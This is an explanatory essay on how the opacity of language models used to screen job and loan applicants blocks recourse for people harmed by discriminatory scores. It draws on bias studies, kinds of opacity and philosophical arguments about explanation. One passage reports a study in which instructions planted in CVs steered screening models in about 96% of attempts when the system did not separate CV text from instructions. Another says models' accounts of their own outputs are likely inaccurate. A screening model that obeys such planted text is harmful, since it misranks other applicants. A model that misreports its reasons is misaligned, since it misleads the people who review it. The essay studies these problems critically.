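# How opacity in language models blocks recourse for people harmed by discriminatory outputs

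## How a language model comes to decide about a person, and what recourse means

A language model is a neural network trained on text that produces an output, such as a score or a recommendation, from a written input called a prompt. Employers use such models to sort job applications, some mortgage lenders have built them into underwriting, and landlords and benefit authorities have begun to use them too. The person the output is about, called the affected person, usually never uses the model. Many legal systems forbid basing such decisions on protected characteristics, which include race, sex, age and disability. Someone who suspects a breach will normally start by asking why the decision went against her. If a language model contributed to the decision, there may be nobody who can answer, partly because companies keep their systems secret and partly because of how the technology works.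 This condition is called opacity, and people have long worried that it leaves those harmed by discriminatory decisions without recourse.

Surveys give a rough idea of how common such tools are in hiring, although they count all kinds of AI, not just language models. SHRM, an American association for human-resources staff, polled 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025, and 27% reported AI in recruiting. *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that 35% of 1,000 US hiring managers polled by the CV-writing service Resume Genius said their companies use AI to screen or rank applications.

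### The rejected applicant

In an invented but typical case, a woman applies to a logistics company to be a payroll administrator. Her CV gives her name, her address and postcode, six years of payroll work and then eighteen months with no employer. The company screens applicants with a tool it rents from a vendor, which built the tool on an AI developer's model. The company is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model to decide.

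The tool first pastes the text of her CV into a prompt, together with the job description and the employer's criteria. Researchers have published similar prompts. The one in *Bias in the Tails* (2026) tells the model to act as a hiring manager, gives it a job description and a summary of the applicant, and asks only for whole-number ratings from 1 to 10 for competence, agency and fit. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) instructed the model to decide on a callback by answering "yes" or "no", without explanation. The logistics company's prompt asks for a score out of 100 and a short rationale. The model returns 61, with two sentences that mention relevant experience and a recent gap in employment.

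The tool then ranks all 240 applicants by score, and her 61 puts her 74th. The recruiter opens the first twenty applications, picks six people to interview, and closes the vacancy. The company emails the applicant to thank her for her interest and tell her it has decided to proceed with other candidates.

Some products show the recruiter more. Ashby, a vendor of recruiting software, advertises that reviewers always see the AI output with citations to the application and then advance or reject the candidate themselves. It is hard to establish how often a human looks at a rejection. In the poll that Bramwell reports, only 6% of hiring managers said that AI can advance or reject people with limited human review. HR Dive reports a different poll, by Resume.org, in which only 26% of the companies using AI required human oversight of every rejection. Both figures could be accurate, since the logistics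 company could truthfully give either answer. Its recruiter makes every final choice of whom to interview, but he has never opened application number 74. Hale (2026) reports a similar real complaint in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*. The plaintiff alleges that Workday's AI screening blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him.

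The materials that bear on what happened lie with several organisations. Arrangements differ from contract to contract, but a typical one looks like this:

| Material | Who usually holds it | What it could help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt, with the employer's criteria | Deployer and vendor | Whether anyone instructed the model to count gaps |
| The model's name and version | Vendor and AI developer | Which model an outsider would have to test |
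| The logs: stored inputs, scores and rationales | Vendor, sometimes the deployer | What the model returned about her and about everyone else |
| The weights, the numbers that make up the model | AI developer, or anyone if the developer publishes them | In principle, how her CV became a 61 |

The applicant has only her own CV and the rejection email, and she may not know that a model was involved.

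Even if she saw the score, she would learn little from it alone. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 CVs and found the cutoff at which each model's scores best matched its own shortlist-or-reject answers. The cutoff was 53 for one model, 56 for another and 73 for the remaining two. A score of 61 therefore corresponds to a shortlisting by two of these models and a rejection by the other two. Roy and colleagues also propose a design for such screeners in which an assessment record keeps the output, any stated reasons and the rules in force, so that someone can review the decision later. Their design shows that deployers can keep such a record, but not that they generally do, let alone that applicants get to see it.

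### From text to score

The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates the numbers for every token based on the tokens before it, using the model's weights, which typically number in the billions. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. It generated both the "61" and the rationale this way.

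In pre-training, the developer adjusts the model's weights over enormous quantities of text until it predicts the next token well. In post-training, the developer adjusts them further so that the model follows instructions and behaves acceptably. Nobody writes a rule such as "subtract ten points for a gap in employment" at either stage. The model instead learns associations, and everything in the prompt can feed into them. A job applicant's name and postcode enter the calculation in the same way as her payroll experience.

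Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, gave 29 models artificial candidate profiles for 177 US occupations, with sex, race and disability stated outright. Models that had been through post-training chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than those without a disability. Models with pre-training alone showed much smaller effects. In matched pairs of the same model before and after post-training, the disability penalty grew by 152%, while the weight on real qualifications grew by 235% to 352%. Post-training therefore made the models more responsive both to qualifications and to who the candidate was. The preference for Black candidates is the opposite of what we would expect if models simply repeated the prejudices of human recruiters.

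CVs seldom state race or disability, so the more practical question is whether models respond to indirect signs such as names. Roy and colleagues put Indian surnames from legally protected castes and tribes, and surnames from outside those groups, on the same CVs and found no significant difference overall. Some individual pairs still received very different scores. On one CV for an IT job, a model gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78, while other pairs differed in the opposite direction. The researchers picked out these pairs after seeing the results, and some of the differences may be chance variation between runs, so the pairs don't prove bias against a group. They do show that similar average scores across groups reveal little about how a model scored one person.

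*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an applicant's location affects language models' lending decisions. It used real US mortgage applications to build 8,373 pairs with identical finances. One application in each pair placed the applicant in a neighbourhood with a large minority population, and the other in a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income. One model refused 54.7% of New York applications in Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0% in the matched white ones, while another showed almost no gap. All four models tested were small by current standards, and the prompt gave the neighbourhood's minority share as a percentage, which is a much stronger signal than a postcode. Telling the models to disregard the neighbourhood did not reliably help, which is less surprising given that the instruction is just more text in the prompt.

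A language model could plausibly infer something about a person from an address alone. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) had models classify voters in North Carolina by race. Unlike the standard statistical method, which relies on the racial make-up of the area, the language model did not misclassify Black voters more often in richer neighbourhoods. In simulated loan applications, *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found that an indirect sign of race, such as the university an applicant had attended, activated the same internal layers of the model as an explicit statement of race.

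Language models can discriminate between job applicants even when their CVs carry no names. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 CVs without names for jobs in Singapore and added only languages, hobbies, club activities and volunteering typical of one ethnic group and sex. On a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, one model scored 0.97 at identifying ethnicity with these details and 0.13 without them. Across 18 models, CVs with markers of Chinese men tended to rank highest and those with markers of Malay and Indian women lowest, although the qualifications were the same. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped markers, so the experiment measures how susceptible the models are, and real CVs may carry fainter signals. But when a company shortlists from the top of a ranking, even small shifts in score can change who is shortlisted.

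On the applicant's eighteen months without a job, Moone (2026), in *MSBA research examines bias in AI résumé screening*, describes a student project at the University of Illinois that compared versions of CVs for 20 job descriptions. In this small sample, unexplained gaps of one or two years clearly lowered the model's scores, while prestigious employers and universities made no significant difference. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models, as a matter of opinion, whether a candidate with an employment gap performs as well as one without, and all ten leaned towards yes. The models and methods differ, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other, but a model's answers to questions about employment gaps are not a sound basis for inferring how it scores them.

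### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination, which US law calls disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. If the logistics company's model would have given the applicant's CV a 78 under a man's name, and gave it a lower score because of her sex, she has suffered direct discrimination.

Indirect discrimination (disparate impact in US terms) is a neutral practice that harms one protected group more than others without adequate justification. Suppose the model takes off the same number of points for every employment gap, whoever has it. One of the researchers points out in NYU's *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* that mothers of young children often have such gaps because of parental leave. The deduction will therefore fall more heavily on women. Whether the deduction is unlawful then depends on whether the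 company can justify it, for instance by showing that recent experience matters for payroll work.

The two are easy to separate in principle, but hard to tell apart when a model has learned to associate a language, a neighbourhood or a club with an ethnic group, because the same lower score could reflect the neutral detail or the group it points to. The mortgage experiment is a borderline case. Neighbourhood is a neutral criterion, but a lender that gives its model the share of minority residents in the neighbourhood can hardly describe that figure as neutral.

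The applicant also cannot rule out that she lost for a reason unrelated to any protected characteristic. When Roy and colleagues showed four models two CVs at a time, all four picked the stronger one more often if it came second. An employer that uses a model to compare candidates in pairs could therefore reject someone because of the order of the CVs.

### Four senses of recourse

Recourse is what an affected person can do about a decision. The word has at least four meanings, and writers on the subject do not always say which one they mean.

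*Understanding* means finding out why the decision came out as it did. The applicant, for example, would learn whether the gap was the reason she didn't get the interview.

*Contesting* is disputing the decision before someone who can reconsider it. She might write that the tool misread her dates, or ask for a person to look at her application. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation. They argue that contesting a decision requires a channel for the challenge and a process for reviewing it, as well as an explanation.

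*Changing the outcome* means getting a different result by changing something within one's control, such as adding a line to the CV that explains the eighteen months. Computer scientists often reserve the word "recourse" for this. Lyons and colleagues note that this usage assumes the original decision was correct and the person is the one who should adapt. That assumption is a poor fit for discrimination. Applying under a man's name might well get her an interview, but it would not remedy the discrimination.

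*Obtaining a remedy* is having the wrong put right, by compensation or by an order to reconsider. This is recourse in the lawyer's sense.

A person can have one of these without the others. A company might settle a claim without disclosing how its tool scored anyone. An applicant might learn exactly why she was rejected and find that no law entitles her to anything.

### The argument from opacity

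With these distinctions in place, the worry about opacity can take the form of a short argument:

1. Recourse against a discriminatory decision requires the reasons for that decision.
2. Nobody can obtain the reasons for a language model's output.
3. So the person harmed by such a decision has no recourse.

A similar problem existed before language models became widespread. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (Edwards and Veale, 2018) describes a credit-scoring algorithm that turns down a loan applicant. She cannot easily tell whether someone entered her data wrongly or what would improve her chances, "let alone prove the system is illegally discriminating against her". The example includes three of the four senses of recourse, and opacity obstructs each of them.

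The conclusion follows if "recourse" and "reasons" each keep one meaning throughout, but the first premise is more plausible for some meanings of "recourse" than for others. If recourse means understanding the decision, the premise is true by definition. If it means contesting the decision, the premise is doubtful, since the applicant can correct a wrong date without knowing how it affected the model's output. If it means changing the outcome, the applicant needs only some change that would have tipped the decision, not a full account of its causes. If it means obtaining a remedy, the need for reasons depends largely on the kind of discrimination. A direct claim requires showing that the treatment was "because of" a protected characteristic, so reasons are very important. An indirect claim concerns effects across a group, and figures for all 240 applicants might reveal more about those effects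 than a perfect explanation of one score. Edwards and Veale similarly caution against relying on explanations, because bias may become visible only when someone looks at everyone the system has processed.

The second premise is ambiguous too. It is strongest if "reasons" means the calculation inside the model that led to 61. If "reasons" means the criteria the company set, those are written in the prompt in ordinary language, and the company could send them to the applicant. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) similarly argues that people exaggerate how far technical opacity rules out useful disclosure, because decision-makers choose which algorithm to use and can reveal a system's objectives or training data even where they cannot explain the model itself. Such disclosures would be informative, but they would not always include what she needs to know. If the prompt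 never mentions gaps, for example, she could not learn from it whether the model marked her down for one.

Some obstacles to recourse would remain even if the model were perfectly transparent. Lyons and colleagues cite findings by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, that US state governments using algorithms had failed to notify people of decisions or tell them how to appeal. An applicant who doesn't know that a model scored her won't know to ask for an explanation of the score. Lyons and colleagues add that cost, lack of time and ignorance of their rights keep people out of court.

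## The kinds of opacity, and which of them can be removed

The premise that nobody can obtain the reasons for a language model's output covers three situations that need different remedies. The vendor may know how its tool treats an employment gap and refuse to tell the applicant. It may send her everything it has, but in a form she cannot understand. Or it may have no explanation to send, because nobody, including the model's developer, can say what produced the 61.

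Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper, *How the Machine "Thinks"*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity. As summarized on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), opacity is intentional when someone conceals a system's workings from the people it affects, illiterate when only people with technical training can understand those workings, and intrinsic when the opacity comes from the system itself. In *Through A Glass, Darkly*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2020) makes nearly the same distinctions, which he calls proprietary, complex and natural opacity, and asks what the law can do about each.

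| What blocks the reasons | Burrell's term | Chesterman's term | What would remove it | What the applicant would gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor will not tell | Intentional | Proprietary | A court order | The prompt, the logs and the other 239 scores |
| She could not follow | Illiterate | Complex | An expert | An account of what those records mean |
| Nobody can say | Intrinsic | Natural | Nothing yet available | How her CV became a 61 |

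The two classifications differ slightly over the middle row. Burrell attributes the opacity to the reader's lack of training, while Chesterman means systems that grew complicated as different people added to them over the years, so that even a trained reader has to work to understand them. Burrell and Chesterman agree that an explanation exists and that someone with the right skills could give it.

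### Secrecy and lack of expertise

Chesterman's main example of secrecy is the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison, citing among other things a high-risk score from a tool called COMPAS. COMPAS, which is not a language model, calculates its score for violent reoffending with an equation that weighs a history of violence and non-compliance against age, age at first arrest and education. Its maker treats the details as a trade secret. Loomis objected that the tool took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that he had not shown that the judge relied on sex in sentencing him, although it acknowledged some uncertainty about how COMPAS used sex. Courts can remove this kind of opacity by ordering disclosure, but people cannot count on them to do so. An order to disclose the equation would probably have resolved the uncertainty in Loomis's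 case, but the court instead required a written warning about the tool's secrecy and limits in future cases.

Disclosure would be enough for the rejected applicant if it showed that the prompt instructed the model to count gaps in her history against her. Otherwise she would need an expert to interpret the records she received.

An expert could tell her which model the vendor used, what its settings mean, and whether the software lost part of her CV when it converted the file to text. Finding out what caused the score is harder. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) examines how someone injured by a cleaning robot, a delivery drone or a classroom robot could prove what went wrong. It concludes that an expert would have great difficulty even if the defendant cooperated and handed over its documentation, training data and logs. One reason is that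 these systems learn statistical associations, which need not correspond to causes. The paper's cases involve mostly physical harm, but it notes that anti-discrimination law faces the same problem. It also quotes an EU expert group's warning that tracing how inputs led to an output may be "difficult, very time-consuming and expensive", and few people would pay for that over a lost chance of an interview.

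### Billions of weights and no list of criteria

If the company had used a paper form that gave five points for each year of payroll work and took off ten for a gap, anyone could have checked the total line by line. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys Opacity Reverse Engineering and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) argues that when organisations build language models into administrative processes, the models replace steps that people could check in this way.

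*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes what takes the place of the form. Before the model produces a score, its layers condense the whole prompt into one long list of numbers, *h*. Every token in the model's vocabulary has its own list, *w*, fixed during training. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives each token, such as "61" or "75", a raw score, *z* = *w* · *h*. Whoever runs the model can print out all of these numbers. But no entry in *h* is labeled "employment gap" or "woman", and each entry depends on the entire prompt, so the applicant could not learn from the printout whether the gap lowered her score.

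Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, reports a distinction by the philosopher Florian Boge that helps show how much the developer, which built the model, could explain. Opacity of training concerns how the developer chose and prepared the data and settings. It is often accidental, and better records would reduce it. Opacity of representation concerns how the finished network encodes what it has learned. Boge considers this kind irreducible, which may be too strong, since researchers are working on methods for reading a model's internals. For now, though, the developer could tell the applicant a good deal about the training but very little about how the weights represent eighteen months without a job.

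### Wording, chance and silent changes

A language model's decision can be difficult even to reconstruct, let alone interpret, partly because the score depends on wording that has nothing to do with merit. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote up each one in five ways: as bullet points, with padding, as paragraphs, in AI-polished prose, and with garbling like that caused by file conversion. Automatic checks confirmed that the facts stayed the same. Six models scored every CV separately, and the researchers compared candidates in pairs. Depending on the model, between 28.5% and 45.6% of the comparisons came out differently when the presentation changed. The model that was best at telling stronger candidates from weaker ones still changed 29.6% of its decisions.

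These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because the study's formula counts a tie that becomes a one-point lead as a change, and all the models were small. The effect still makes it harder to explain a decision. Garbled layout disrupted one model the most, altering 47.2% of its comparisons. If something similar lowered the applicant's score, the true explanation of her rejection would involve a conversion error that neither she nor the recruiter saw.

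Her position in the ranking also depends on what other applicants wrote, including text they may have hidden from human readers. Roy and colleagues planted instructions to the model in the body of CVs. About 96% of these attempts worked when the system did not try to separate CV text from instructions, and fewer than 6% worked when it did.

Chance enters when the software picks a token. It first converts the raw scores into probabilities, using a setting called the temperature, *T*:

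P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) ÷ the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*) over all tokens *j*

Suppose the raw scores are 2.0 for "61", 1.5 for "68" and 1.0 for "75", and every other token is too unlikely to matter. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 51%, 31% and 19%, so the same CV would score higher than 61 in almost half of all runs. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "61" rises to 67%. As the temperature approaches zero, the software always picks "61".

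*Thought Branches* (2025) had Qwen3-8B judge CVs for an IT job, running each prompt 100 times. On eight prompts the answer varied, and the model answered "yes" in 46% of runs on average. The paper selected these eight because they varied, so the figure does not show how common such cases are. But a candidate who received a "no" from a single run of one of these prompts was largely unlucky. There are reasons why the model gave "no" the probability it did, but no further reason why the random draw produced it. A protected characteristic could therefore lower someone's chances without changing the result of the single run used to decide.

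Engineers can remove most of this uncertainty. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a run will usually repeat if the model, the prompt, the settings and the state of the random-number generator stay the same. Commercial services add more variation because they process many customers' requests together in batches. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports findings by the company Thinking Machines Lab that the size of these batches is the main reason outputs vary even at temperature zero. Engineers have since built systems that avoid this problem but run somewhat slower. An exact replay would prove to the applicant that the model produced her 61, but it wouldn't show her why.

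A replay also requires the same model, and the model may have changed. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that offer their own models over the internet. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one described in the company's published safety tests. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. A dated version name is more informative, but the configuration behind it can still change while the provider regards it as the same model (*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, 2026).

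In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 model services every hour for more than four months and detected 37 likely changes. Most services stayed stable over that period, but a discrimination claim can take much longer.

A change of model version can affect applicants' marks, though how much will vary. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), GPT-5.1 gave CVs the highest average marks of the models compared, and its successor GPT-5.2 gave lower marks, particularly on content and structure. If a vendor switched from one to the other halfway through a recruitment round, later applicants could receive lower marks for comparable CVs. If an applicant sues a year later, the model may no longer be available. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until September.

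Silent changes are easier to fix than the opacity of the weights. The hosting company Replicate identifies each model by a hash, a code computed from the model's contents that changes if the contents do, and keeps old versions available. An expert who finds the hash in the logs can therefore confirm that she is testing the right model. Abraham and Bucknall found no other company in their sample that did this, but Replicate's example shows that other companies could choose to do the same.

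### The deployer cannot look inside either

The logistics company is in a weak position too, because the model behind its rented tool runs on somebody else's computers. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers change a model's weights, safety policies and infrastructure while keeping its address the same, and the businesses that depend on the model can't control these changes. It recommends that those businesses run their own tests before accepting an update. Such tests could alert the logistics company to a shift in scores but would not explain any individual score.

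The company may not be able to tell whether a decision was close. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the model services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, would return token probabilities. With the rest, a company that receives "61", for example, cannot see whether "68" was nearly as likely.

If the recruiter tells the applicant that he doesn't know why she scored 61, he may well be telling the truth. A court order against his employer would produce the employer's records, and perhaps the prompt. The order would have to reach the vendor and the developer, who may be in other countries, to obtain the version history and the weights. The employer could make this easier by requiring the vendor, in their contract, to log the prompt, the settings and the exact version for every applicant.

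### Not knowing that there was a model

All of this assumes that the applicant has begun to ask questions, but her rejection email gave her no reason to. Chesterman calls this the Catch-22 of opacity, because opacity hides the facts that would justify a challenge, and "people do not know what they don't know". He adds that several public bodies have kept their use of opaque algorithms secret, and that a system that relies on individuals to request information will help only the most motivated.

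This obstacle comes before the others and is also the easiest to remove, because one sentence in the email would be enough. A 2016 French law, which Chesterman cites, requires administrative bodies to tell people explicitly when an individual decision is based on algorithmic processing, but it does not apply to private employers such as the logistics company.

### A model with nothing hidden

A case where nobody is hiding anything is a hard test of the division between the kinds of opacity. Suppose the logistics company runs an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, on its own machines. The company tells the applicant this and gives her the weights, the full prompt, her CV as the software read it, the settings and the state of the random-number generator. It also pays for an expert of her choice.

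She needs information about the whole system, because the published weights alone do not determine the outcome. Roy and colleagues treat the prompt, the screening rules and the form of the answer as parts of the system that an auditor has to examine. Hosting companies can also run the same public weights at different numerical precisions, and 34 of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected affected open-weight models.

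With all of this information, the expert can rerun the calculation and get 61, but she still can't tell from the calculation whether the gap, the postcode or the applicant's name lowered the score. Researchers who study open-weight models have the same problem. Chen and Xiao had full access to their six models, but they altered CVs and observed the scores to establish that garbled text changed the decisions. Anyone who could submit CVs to the models could have done the same without examining the weights.

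Such a model's complete calculation is public and can fairly be called the reason for its output, but that does not help the applicant. A court would want to know whether her sex made a difference, and a judge could not tell that from a few billion multiplications. Burrell and Chesterman are therefore right to treat this difficulty as a separate kind of opacity, which remains after secrecy and lack of expertise are removed. The boundary with lack of expertise is less firm than their terms suggest, however. If someone finds a reliable way to translate a model's internals into ordinary concepts, experts will be able to overcome what is now natural opacity.

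Disclosure would still improve the applicant's position considerably. Her expert could run the CV a thousand times under a man's name, then a thousand times with the gap filled in, and do the same for the other 239 applicants. Chesterman observes that algorithms are easier to examine in this respect than human employers, if testers get access. Testers may not get access to a rented model, because six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined have contract terms that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be used against it.

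## What a refused person is owed: explanation and justification

An expert with enough access could show that an applicant's name lowered her score. That would not settle whether she has grounds for complaint, which is hard to decide if the company had a good reason to turn her down anyway.

Suppose the logistics company is also hiring lorry drivers, and its advertisement requires a heavy-goods licence. A woman with a recognisably Bangladeshi name applies. She has driven vans for nine years but does not hold the licence. The model scores her CV 38, and nobody opens her application. An expert later reruns the CV many times. It averages 71, enough for an interview, when it has an English name and still no licence. It stays close to 38 when it has her own name and the licence is added.

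An explanation would show how her name caused the refusal. A justification would show that acceptable reasons support the decision, whether or not anyone acted on them. The company can easily give one here, since she could not lawfully drive its lorries. Philosophers also speak of a motivating reason, which is the reason for which somebody took the decision. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) distinguishes this from a cause using the example of Aruna, who fails to collect a friend from the airport because she is ill. The illness explains her absence, but it isn't a consideration she acted on.

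A recruiter who threw the application away because he disliked the name would have had a motivating reason, though a bad one. The recruiter in this case passed her over because her score was low, and he did not know what had lowered it. The model probably had no reason at all. Only the missing licence could justify the refusal, but it did not cause the refusal.

### What the unlicensed driver can complain of

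A rejected applicant who wasn't qualified for the job can't base her complaint on her qualifications. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022), considers cases where someone uses power improperly but reaches a result that good reasons support. He accepts that such a decision may infringe the affected person's right to due process, but thinks she will often have no valid complaint about it. In his view, the clear grievance belongs to the other members of the community, who are entitled to control how anyone uses power over them.

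That seems to understate her complaint when the flaw is discrimination. An applicant with an English name and no licence would have got an interview. Her complaint is that the company treated her worse than him, which holds whether or not she deserved the interview. How serious it is depends partly on what the company does next with applicants like him. If it checks licences at the interview and rejects everyone without one, she missed an interview that would not have led to a job. If it hires some of them and pays for their training, the licence was never really a requirement, and the justification fails as well.

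She also has reason to worry about her next application. Lazar argues that proper procedures should protect people from "accidentally justified decisions" as well as from unjustified ones, because someone who gets the right result by luck is not secure. The company might truthfully write to her that the post requires a heavy-goods licence, which she lacks. She might then spend months and a good deal of money getting the licence, apply again, and score 38.

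So a justification cannot replace an explanation where discrimination is the worry, but an explanation may not be enough either. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2025) object that current methods mostly describe how a system works, and they want the people affected to receive justifications. Their point matters most when the detail that counted against an applicant is less blatant than a name. An applicant who learns that volunteering at a particular club lowered her score by nine points knows a cause, but she can't tell whether the deduction was wrong until somebody gives her a reason why the club should count or admits that there is none.

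### Why decision-makers might owe reasons

Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is people's ability to represent their interests to those who decide about them and to find their way through the rules. Her argument has roughly five steps:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy. It lets them influence the rules, plan around them, and challenge mistakes and unfairness.
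2. An institution with power over people who cannot realistically avoid it is legitimate and fair only if they can do these things.
3. Opaque algorithms, like opaque bureaucracies, threaten this ability.
4. Explanations are necessary to protect it, because mere evidence of wrongdoing is not enough.
5. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

Vredenburgh argues that evidence without an explanation is not enough, and tests the claim on the case of Kyle Behm. In 2012 and 2013 Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified. All the applications involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him without explanation. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father filed a discrimination complaint with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. His father could act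 on this evidence without an explanation, but Vredenburgh points out that he was a retired lawyer. Most people with the same evidence would not have recognised its significance unless told why employers thought the test relevant.

Explanations detailed enough to be accurate may be too complicated for most people to use, and simple ones may be wrong. Vredenburgh proposes that decision-makers explain the general rules they apply and the reasons for those rules, and that people have access to free expert help. For a complex algorithm, engineers can build a simpler model with explicit rules and check that its outputs match the algorithm's. The institution would then use the complex model to make decisions and the simple one to explain them. She does not think the institution would usually have to disclose the reasons that motivated an individual decision.

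Her example is an Australian government system for detecting overpaid welfare benefits. It spread each claimant's annual income evenly across the year, so it assigned seasonal workers income for periods when they had earned little or nothing. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without knowing anything more about how the system had handled their own case.

Publicity worked there because the published rule produced the debts. The logistics company could publish its rule that drivers need a licence and give an excellent reason for it, but the rejected driver would still learn nothing about the effect of her name. A simplified copy of the model might not show this effect either, if it matched the original for most applicants but not for her. Vredenburgh would instead look for discrimination in patterns across applicants. A free expert who hears from many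 rejected applicants could notice that people with certain names keep failing, and the company would then have to justify its practice.

She argues that lenders owe an explanation for every refusal, but employers owe one only when there is evidence of discrimination, partly because less depends on a single job application. This contrast is less convincing when many employers use the same tool, since one flaw can then exclude someone from much of the labour market. She leaves open how many employment decisions require explanations.

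Lazar defines power as the ability to shape the prospects, options and attitudes of people who cannot do the same in return. AI gives companies and governments more of this power. He argues that using it is normally permissible only for justified ends, through proper procedures and with the authority to do so. He then argues that nobody can meet the requirements of procedure and authority in secret.

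To show that this holds for authority, Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables through a computer system that picks them at random, notifies them directly and keeps no record. When a constable orders a passer-by to pick up litter, neither of them can establish that the constable has any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to confer it. Reasonably competent citizens must therefore be able to determine whether power is legitimate, which requires those who hold it to be able to explain their decisions.

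According to Lazar, the powerful owe these explanations mainly to the political community, which can receive them through its representatives. They need not explain every decision if they could do so on request, and an account of the whole system is often enough. That account should show whether the system treats like cases alike, which would expose what happened to the driver. It is less clear that a logistics company owes anyone such an account. Lazar distinguishes the power that authorities exercise in the public's name from the market power of companies, which the public only permits. He accepts that the full procedural standards may not apply to companies, so his argument is stronger against a benefits authority than against a private employer.

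The duty might instead arise from the relationship between the decision-maker and the person. Grant, Behrends and Basl argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that using automated systems sometimes violates duties of consideration, which concern both what decision-makers believe and what they do. In hiring, the argument might be that a recruiter owes it to an applicant to judge her on relevant grounds and to let those grounds settle the decision. If he relied on a score without knowing whether it reflected relevant grounds, he would fail to do this, and could wrong her even if the score led him to the right result.

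This comes closest to describing what went wrong for the driver, because nobody weighed either her nine years of driving or her missing licence. It may be too broad, however, since a recruiter who stops reading after twenty applications also fails to consider the remaining applicants, with or without a model. The duty is easier to defend when more is at stake. Susienka argues in *Philosophy of AI* that people sentenced to life in prison or denied cover for life-saving treatment deserve a decision-maker who appreciates what is at stake for their particular lives. An employer with hundreds of applicants probably owes each of them much less, but surely it has a duty at least not to reject them for their names.

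### Whether it makes sense to ask a model for reasons

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that explanations would be valuable but doubts that people have a right to them. People want explanations so that they can judge whether a decision was fair, pursue their own goals and assess wider social harm. For these purposes they need to know the difference-makers, the factors without which the decision would have been different. Sometimes they also need to know why a factor made a difference. If a bank refuses someone a mortgage because she has no long-term loan history, it matters whether the bank treats that history as a sign of responsible borrowing or merely of wealth.

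An opaque system may provide neither an explanation nor a justification. Taylor considers it an open question whether anyone can reliably identify which factors made the difference to a complex system's decision. She also thinks that asking for reasons treats the decision-maker as a rational agent, and she compares asking an automated system for reasons to asking a cloud why it rained. A refused person could ask the company that uses the system, but companies often conceal their reasons. A right to explanation would also demand far more openness than anyone ever required of bank managers. She therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, for example by whether they consistently favour the rich.

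People who face discrimination may need less explanation than Taylor supposes. The driver's expert found a difference-maker, her name, by changing the CV and rerunning the model, which requires access to the model but no insight into its weights. The driver also doesn't need to know why her name counted, since hardly any reason would make it acceptable. Judging the model by its outcomes would not help her much. A fair process could also have turned her down, so the problem shows only in a comparison of many applicants. That comparison might well lead the company to replace the model, but it would not tell her what happened to her own application.

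### Human recruiters are opaque too

People who demand explanations from models may be applying a double standard, because humans often rationalise their own decisions after the fact. Lazar discusses this objection with reference to work by John Zerilli and colleagues. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, illustrates it with a firm that offers a student a place on its summer programme. Each interviewer may explain the offer differently, and nobody could state how much the student's grades, knowledge of Arabic or body language counted. The firm can name only the main factors, which Debevoise calls rationale explainability and considers sufficient. US credit law requires much the same when a lender refuses a loan. Debevoise then imagines a tool that scores CVs from 1 to 10 and can name the two factors that weighed most heavily, but not their exact weights, and asks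 whether that is any different from a human reviewer.

The comparison would be fair if a tool could do this reliably. But Debevoise also warns that a language model's explanation of its own output is almost certainly inaccurate. A company that uses a language model to score CVs therefore can't get the two factors just by asking the model for them, and experiments on models' stated reasons support this warning.

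Lazar replies that institutions can explain their decisions without access to anyone's private thoughts. They can show what procedure they followed, what evidence they used, who had the authority to decide and whether they treated similar cases the same way. Companies that use algorithms could meet the same standard.

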